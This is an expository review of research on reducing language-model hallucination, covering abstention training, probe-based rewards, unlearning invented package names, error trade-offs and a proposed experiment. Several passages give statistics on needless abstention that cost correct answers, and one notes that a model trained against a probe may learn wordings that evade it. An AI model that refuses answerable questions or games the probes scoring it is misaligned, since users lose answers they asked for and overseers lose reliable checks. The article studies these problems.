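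We can also estimate how many wrong answers each method prevented from the study's other scores, assuming that training taught the model no new answers outside Pararel. For every 100 questions in TriviaQA, refusal fine-tuning prevented about 16 wrong answers and lost 42 correct ones, while the confidence reward prevented about 12 and lost 7. On Natural Questions, which was harder for the model, the confidence reward prevented about 40 wrong answers and lost 15 correct ones.

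The loss may be smaller than it looks, because the model still writes an answer before marking it "unsure", and some of those answers are right. But the method relies on agreement between samples, so a model that always answers "Chicago" when asked where Obama was born gets the confidence reward for being sure. Only the reward for accuracy discourages that answer, and only for questions in the training data.

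### Comparing the result with the right baseline

In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to abstain when a question lacks necessary information or rests on a false premise, and to explain what is wrong with the question. They first fine-tuned it on 4,600 examples, then used reinforcement learning on a mix of about 70% answerable and 30% unanswerable problems.

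On an answerable problem, the model scored 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for abstaining. On an unanswerable one, it scored 0.3 for abstaining and another 0.7 if it also identified the problem correctly. It could earn one more point for using the required format. The table shows the results on the paper's own test, which covers math, science, reading comprehension and several other subjects.

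| Version of the model | Correct on answerable questions | Abstained on answerable questions | Abstained on unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 48.8% | 18.8% | 9.4% |
| Original, with five examples in the prompt | 50.4% | 23.2% | 59.2% |
| Abstain-R1 | 57.2% | 20.4% | 68.1% |
| Abstain-R1 with no penalty for needless abstention | 46.1% | 36.2% | 82.4% |
| Same training without unanswerable questions | 67.5% | 0.5% | 4.4% |

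Liang and colleagues conclude that the model learned to abstain while preserving its performance on answerable questions. Its accuracy did rise by 8.4 points compared with the original model, but training on answerable questions alone would have raised it by 18.7 points, so learning to abstain reduced the gain by about 10 points.

Abstain-R1 also answered fewer of the answerable questions wrong, 22.4% compared with 32% for the version that never learned to abstain. So roughly half of the extra abstentions replaced correct answers. That is a poor tradeoff on answerable questions alone, but the same training also made the model abstain on 68% of the unanswerable ones instead of 4%.

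Some of the lost answers were probably derivations, because the test includes math problems. The study doesn't report accuracy for math separately, so we can't tell whether accuracy fell more for derived answers than for recalled ones.

The second row of the table suggests that the original model already had much of the ability to abstain. A prompt with five worked examples, only one of them unanswerable, raised abstention on unanswerable questions from 9.4% to 59.2% without changing any parameters.

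### Using probes as a reward

Steering along the directions that probes find has often failed to correct false answers. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) at Goodfire, an interpretability company, instead used probes as a low-compute source of reward in reinforcement learning. They trained Google's Gemma 3 12B to write long factual answers.

In their system, one probe finds the factual claims in the model's text, and a second estimates whether each claim is false. When the second probe flags a claim, the model gets a new prompt to keep, retract or correct it. Two more probes score the retractions and corrections, and those scores are the main part of the reward. The researchers trained all the probes to imitate Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had checked the claims by searching the web. Using probes made each reward about 90 times cheaper than using Gemini.

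A model trained against a probe may learn to evade it. Prasad and colleagues reduced this risk by applying their probes to the hidden states of a frozen copy of the original model, so training couldn't alter those states directly. The model could still learn wordings that produce misleading states in the frozen copy.

The full system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model, while performance on standard benchmarks stayed about the same. But only 10 of those 58 percentage points came from the trained model hallucinating less before any correction. Another 35 came from inserting corrections as the model wrote, which made the rest of the answer more accurate, and 13 came from the corrections themselves. The gains from correction require the probes to keep running, and the full 58% reduction also requires choosing the best of 32 attempted corrections each time.

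Most of the improvement therefore came from checking claims after the model wrote them. Checking should interfere less with recall and inference than training the model not to produce the claims, although a model that retracts claims will sometimes retract true ones.

### Removing one narrow kind of false answer

Another approach is to remove a single kind of hallucination. Models that write code sometimes import software packages that don't exist. An attacker can publish malicious code under the invented name, and anyone who follows the model's instructions will install it. Spracklen, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Ghostbusters*, tried to remove these names from two DeepSeek coding models using a method they call adaptive unlearning.

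The model first writes code and lists the packages it needs. A program looks up each name in PyPI, the main registry of Python packages. Training then lowers the probability of the tokens in invented names, raises it for the tokens in real names, and keeps the probabilities of all other tokens close to what they were before. When a prompt stops producing invented names, the model rephrases it and the process continues.

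The table compares this with two simpler methods. Gradient ascent directly trains the model to give the invented names lower probability. Partial model collapse repeatedly trains the model on selected examples of its own output. The coding score is the average of four standard tests.

| Model | Method | Invented packages | Coding score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | None | 21.2% | 67.0% |
| 7B | Gradient ascent | 7.2% | 67.0% |
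| 7B | Partial model collapse | 11.8% | 51.7% |
| 7B | Adaptive unlearning | 2.6% | 68.6% |
| 16B | None | 27.8% | 77.4% |
| 16B | Gradient ascent | 13.8% | 77.4% |
| 16B | Partial model collapse | 16.7% | 67.8% |
| 16B | Adaptive unlearning | 6.1% | 73.2% |

Adaptive unlearning removed 88% of the smaller model's invented packages without reducing its coding ability. In the larger model it removed 78%, but the coding score fell by 4.2 points. Gradient ascent halved the larger model's invented packages with almost no loss of coding ability, so the larger drop came with the attempt to remove more. Spracklen and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the larger model lost coding ability because it uses only a fraction of its parameters for each token, which spreads the training signal thinly.

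The model still named packages after training. For a web framework that had to support the WSGI and ASGI interfaces, it first recommended packages named "wsgi" and "asgi", which the registry check rejected. During training, the probabilities of these two names fell toward zero, while those of two real alternatives, "uvicorn" and "wsgiref", rose almost to certainty. Inventing "wsgi" is a reasonable extrapolation, since many packages are named after what they support, but training replaced the results of that guess with specific facts.

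It is less clear how far this generalizes, because the training used only 20 prompts and the 40 test prompts were variants of them. The model may have learned which packages suit these tasks and might still invent package names for other tasks. The registry check also doesn't test whether a real package is the right one for the job.

The side effects may be wider than the coding scores suggest. In the smaller model, KL divergence, which measures how much the output probabilities changed, was 1.42 for questions about packages, 0.99 for general instructions and only 0.08 for ordinary code. The researchers did not test whether the model still followed general instructions as well as before.

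### Fixing one error and causing another

In *PRISM*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for side effects of this kind with a benchmark of 9,448 questions. (An unrelated 2024 recipe for building datasets has the same name.) The benchmark separates errors that come from wrong or confused knowledge, missing knowledge, faulty reasoning and failure to follow instructions. Its "hallucination rate" is 100 minus the model's score, so it counts every kind of error.

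The researchers compared the base version of Llama 3.1 8B with its instruction-tuned version and with one fine-tuned on worked solutions to elementary math problems. These are the error rates:

| Type of question | Base model | Instruction-tuned | Tuned on math reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong or confused knowledge | 43.2% | 38.6% | 67.0% |
| Missing knowledge | 12.0% | 11.8% | 29.6% |
| Following instructions | 35.3% | 33.8% | 61.9% |
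| Math reasoning | 95.0% | 95.2% | 89.1% |

Tuning on math reduced math errors by 6 points and increased the other kinds of errors by 18 to 27 points. Wu and colleagues conclude that methods for reducing hallucination tend to improve one ability while worsening another. But fine-tuning a small model on a narrow task often damages its other abilities, whatever the task, so the experiment doesn't show that better reasoning has to cause worse recall.

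Their results for 24 finished models make it less likely that good reasoning has to come at the expense of recall. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest overall error rate, with rates from 6% to 20% across the four types of question, and it made fewer errors of every type than many of the other models.

Reasoning while answering can also replace one error with another. In *Distortion Instead of Hallucination*, Niimi (2026) asked GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash for ten well-known journal articles on each of 25 topics in computer science, a field where many of the best-known papers appeared at conferences instead. With reasoning off or at its minimum, the models listed other kinds of papers 75% and 66% of the time, respectively, usually with accurate details. With more reasoning, they did so only 13% and 26% of the time.

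Some of the papers that now appeared to satisfy the rule did not. With reasoning, 11% to 13% of the references were real papers with altered details, such as a conference paper listed under a journal, and 11% to 12% were entirely invented. On a scale from 0 for an invented reference to 2 for an accurate one, GPT-5.2's average rose slightly, from 1.48 to 1.56, while Gemini's fell from 1.57 to 1.37.

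The prompt partly caused these errors. Niimi required ten articles and told the models to fill in every field, so a model that could recall only four suitable articles had no option to return a shorter list. A model that must follow a rule and cannot abstain will sometimes produce a false statement to comply.

### Effects on new ideas

If invention and hallucination share a mechanism, suppressing one might make a model less inventive. Banerjee, Wangsajaya and colleagues (2025), in *Does Less Hallucination Mean Less Creativity?*, tested three methods that leave a model's parameters unchanged:

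- Chain of Verification has the model draft an answer, write questions that would check it, answer them and then revise the draft.
- DoLa, short for Decoding by Contrasting Layers, subtracts an earlier layer's predictions from the final layer's, which favors tokens that gain support in the later layers.
- Retrieval finds relevant documents and adds them to the prompt.

The researchers expected all three to reduce creativity. They measured two kinds of it in models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. Convergent creativity means solving a problem correctly within its constraints. In programming, the score was the share of programs that passed every test and avoided all the forbidden techniques. Divergent creativity means producing unusual ideas, and the score there was

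divergent score = techniques that no human solution used ÷ all techniques in the program

averaged over the programs. They also had some of the models write stories, and measured divergent creativity by the variety of word sequences.

None of the methods changed convergent creativity much. Chain of Verification raised divergent creativity in most models, typically by 2% to 8% and by as much as 12.5% in the smallest. DoLa usually lowered it, by up to 2.5% in programming and 8% in stories. Retrieval, which the researchers tested only on programming, had no consistent effect.

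Probes on the early layers best predicted creative output, so Banerjee and colleagues suggest that DoLa subtracts something this output needs. When they strengthened the layers most linked to creativity and weakened those least linked to it, divergent creativity rose and convergent creativity did not fall.

The study reports no hallucination rates, so it doesn't show that the methods reduced false answers in these models, or that a larger decrease in false answers would have reduced creativity more. The divergent score is also a weak measure of useful invention, because a program that fails every test can still score high. Convergent creativity, which barely changed, is closer to true extrapolation because it requires a working solution to a problem with unusual constraints.

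### Retrieval and outside checking

Retrieval and outside checks can't damage what a model has stored or how it combines facts, because they don't alter the model. A search can also supply facts that the model never stored. If the search finds the birthplaces of both Obama and Presley, the model can still work out which is further west.

There is good evidence that supplying facts helps when the facts are relevant. Errors on Hu and colleagues' questions about scientists almost disappeared when the prompt included full profiles. Retrieval did less well in Banerjee and colleagues' test, where its effects on divergent creativity ranged from about −5% to +3%, but the documents were mostly programming tutorials and reference pages, a poor match for problems written as stories.

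Retrieved text can also mislead a model. In examples that Wu and colleagues examined, a model that lacked the necessary knowledge concentrated its attention on false clues in the prompt and gave a confident wrong answer. Retrieval therefore makes accuracy depend less on the model's memory and more on the quality of the documents.

A checker can instead examine the answer after the model has written it. This is simple for software packages, because a program can look up every name before anyone installs anything. Spracklen and colleagues argue that unlearning is still useful because a check adds a delay, needs access to the registry and may have to reject several attempts in a row. The check also fails if an attacker has already registered the invented name. Unlearning has a similar weakness, because the training would then treat the malicious package as real and reinforce it.

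Few other subjects have a complete list of valid answers. Without one, a model can check its own answers, as in Chain of Verification or Kalai and colleagues' consistency check, but it will tend to miss errors it makes every time.

### The cost that nobody has isolated

Together, these studies measured correct answers to ordinary factual questions, needless abstention, coding ability, performance on standard benchmarks and two kinds of creativity. None of them separates questions whose answers a model has stored from questions whose answers it has to derive from stored facts. Abstain-R1's math problems and Banerjee and colleagues' programming problems come closest, but their prompts supply most of the necessary information.

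Abstention training might suppress derived answers more than recalled ones, because models often have weaker internal support for an answer that combines several facts. Training a model to abstain whenever support is weak could remove many correct derivations while preserving nearly all direct recall, and tests of direct recall would not reveal the loss.

An experiment with invented people could measure it. Researchers would fine-tune a model on short texts about several hundred people. For half of them, the texts would state the city of birth, chosen at random from real cities in countries with different currencies. For the other half, the texts would be just as long but give only a job and an employer. Both halves would then be about equally familiar, and their names would carry no clue to the answer. The researchers would ask two questions about each person:

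| Question | People whose birthplace the model has learned | People whose birthplace it has not |
|---|---|---|
| In which city was this person born? | Recall | Should abstain |
| What is the currency of the country where this person was born? | Derivation | Should abstain |

The researchers would keep only the people for whom the model answered both questions correctly whenever it had learned the birthplace. They would then train one copy of the model to abstain, using only the question about cities and only some of these people. A control copy would get the same amount of training without any abstentions. Abstain-R1 shows why the control is necessary, because comparing only with the original model would have hidden the 10-point loss.

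Both copies would then answer questions about the remaining people, first with permission to abstain and then under an instruction to give their best answer. This makes it possible to distinguish two kinds of loss:

withheld = correct answers when told to answer − correct answers when free to abstain

damaged = control copy's correct answers − abstaining copy's correct answers, both when told to answer

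Suppose, with invented numbers, that the control copy answers 90 of 100 currency questions correctly when told to answer. The abstaining copy answers 60 correctly when free to abstain and 88 when told to answer. Its training has damaged its ability to derive two answers and led it to withhold 28 that it can still derive. If it still answers 85 of 100 questions about cities when free to abstain, the training has suppressed derivation far more than recall. A better method would keep the currency and city scores close while the model abstained just as often about people whose birthplaces it never learned.

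Facts learned in a short fine-tuning run may not behave like facts learned in pretraining, so the researchers should repeat the test with questions about real people. They would need a model with public training data to confirm that no document already contained the answers to the derived questions.
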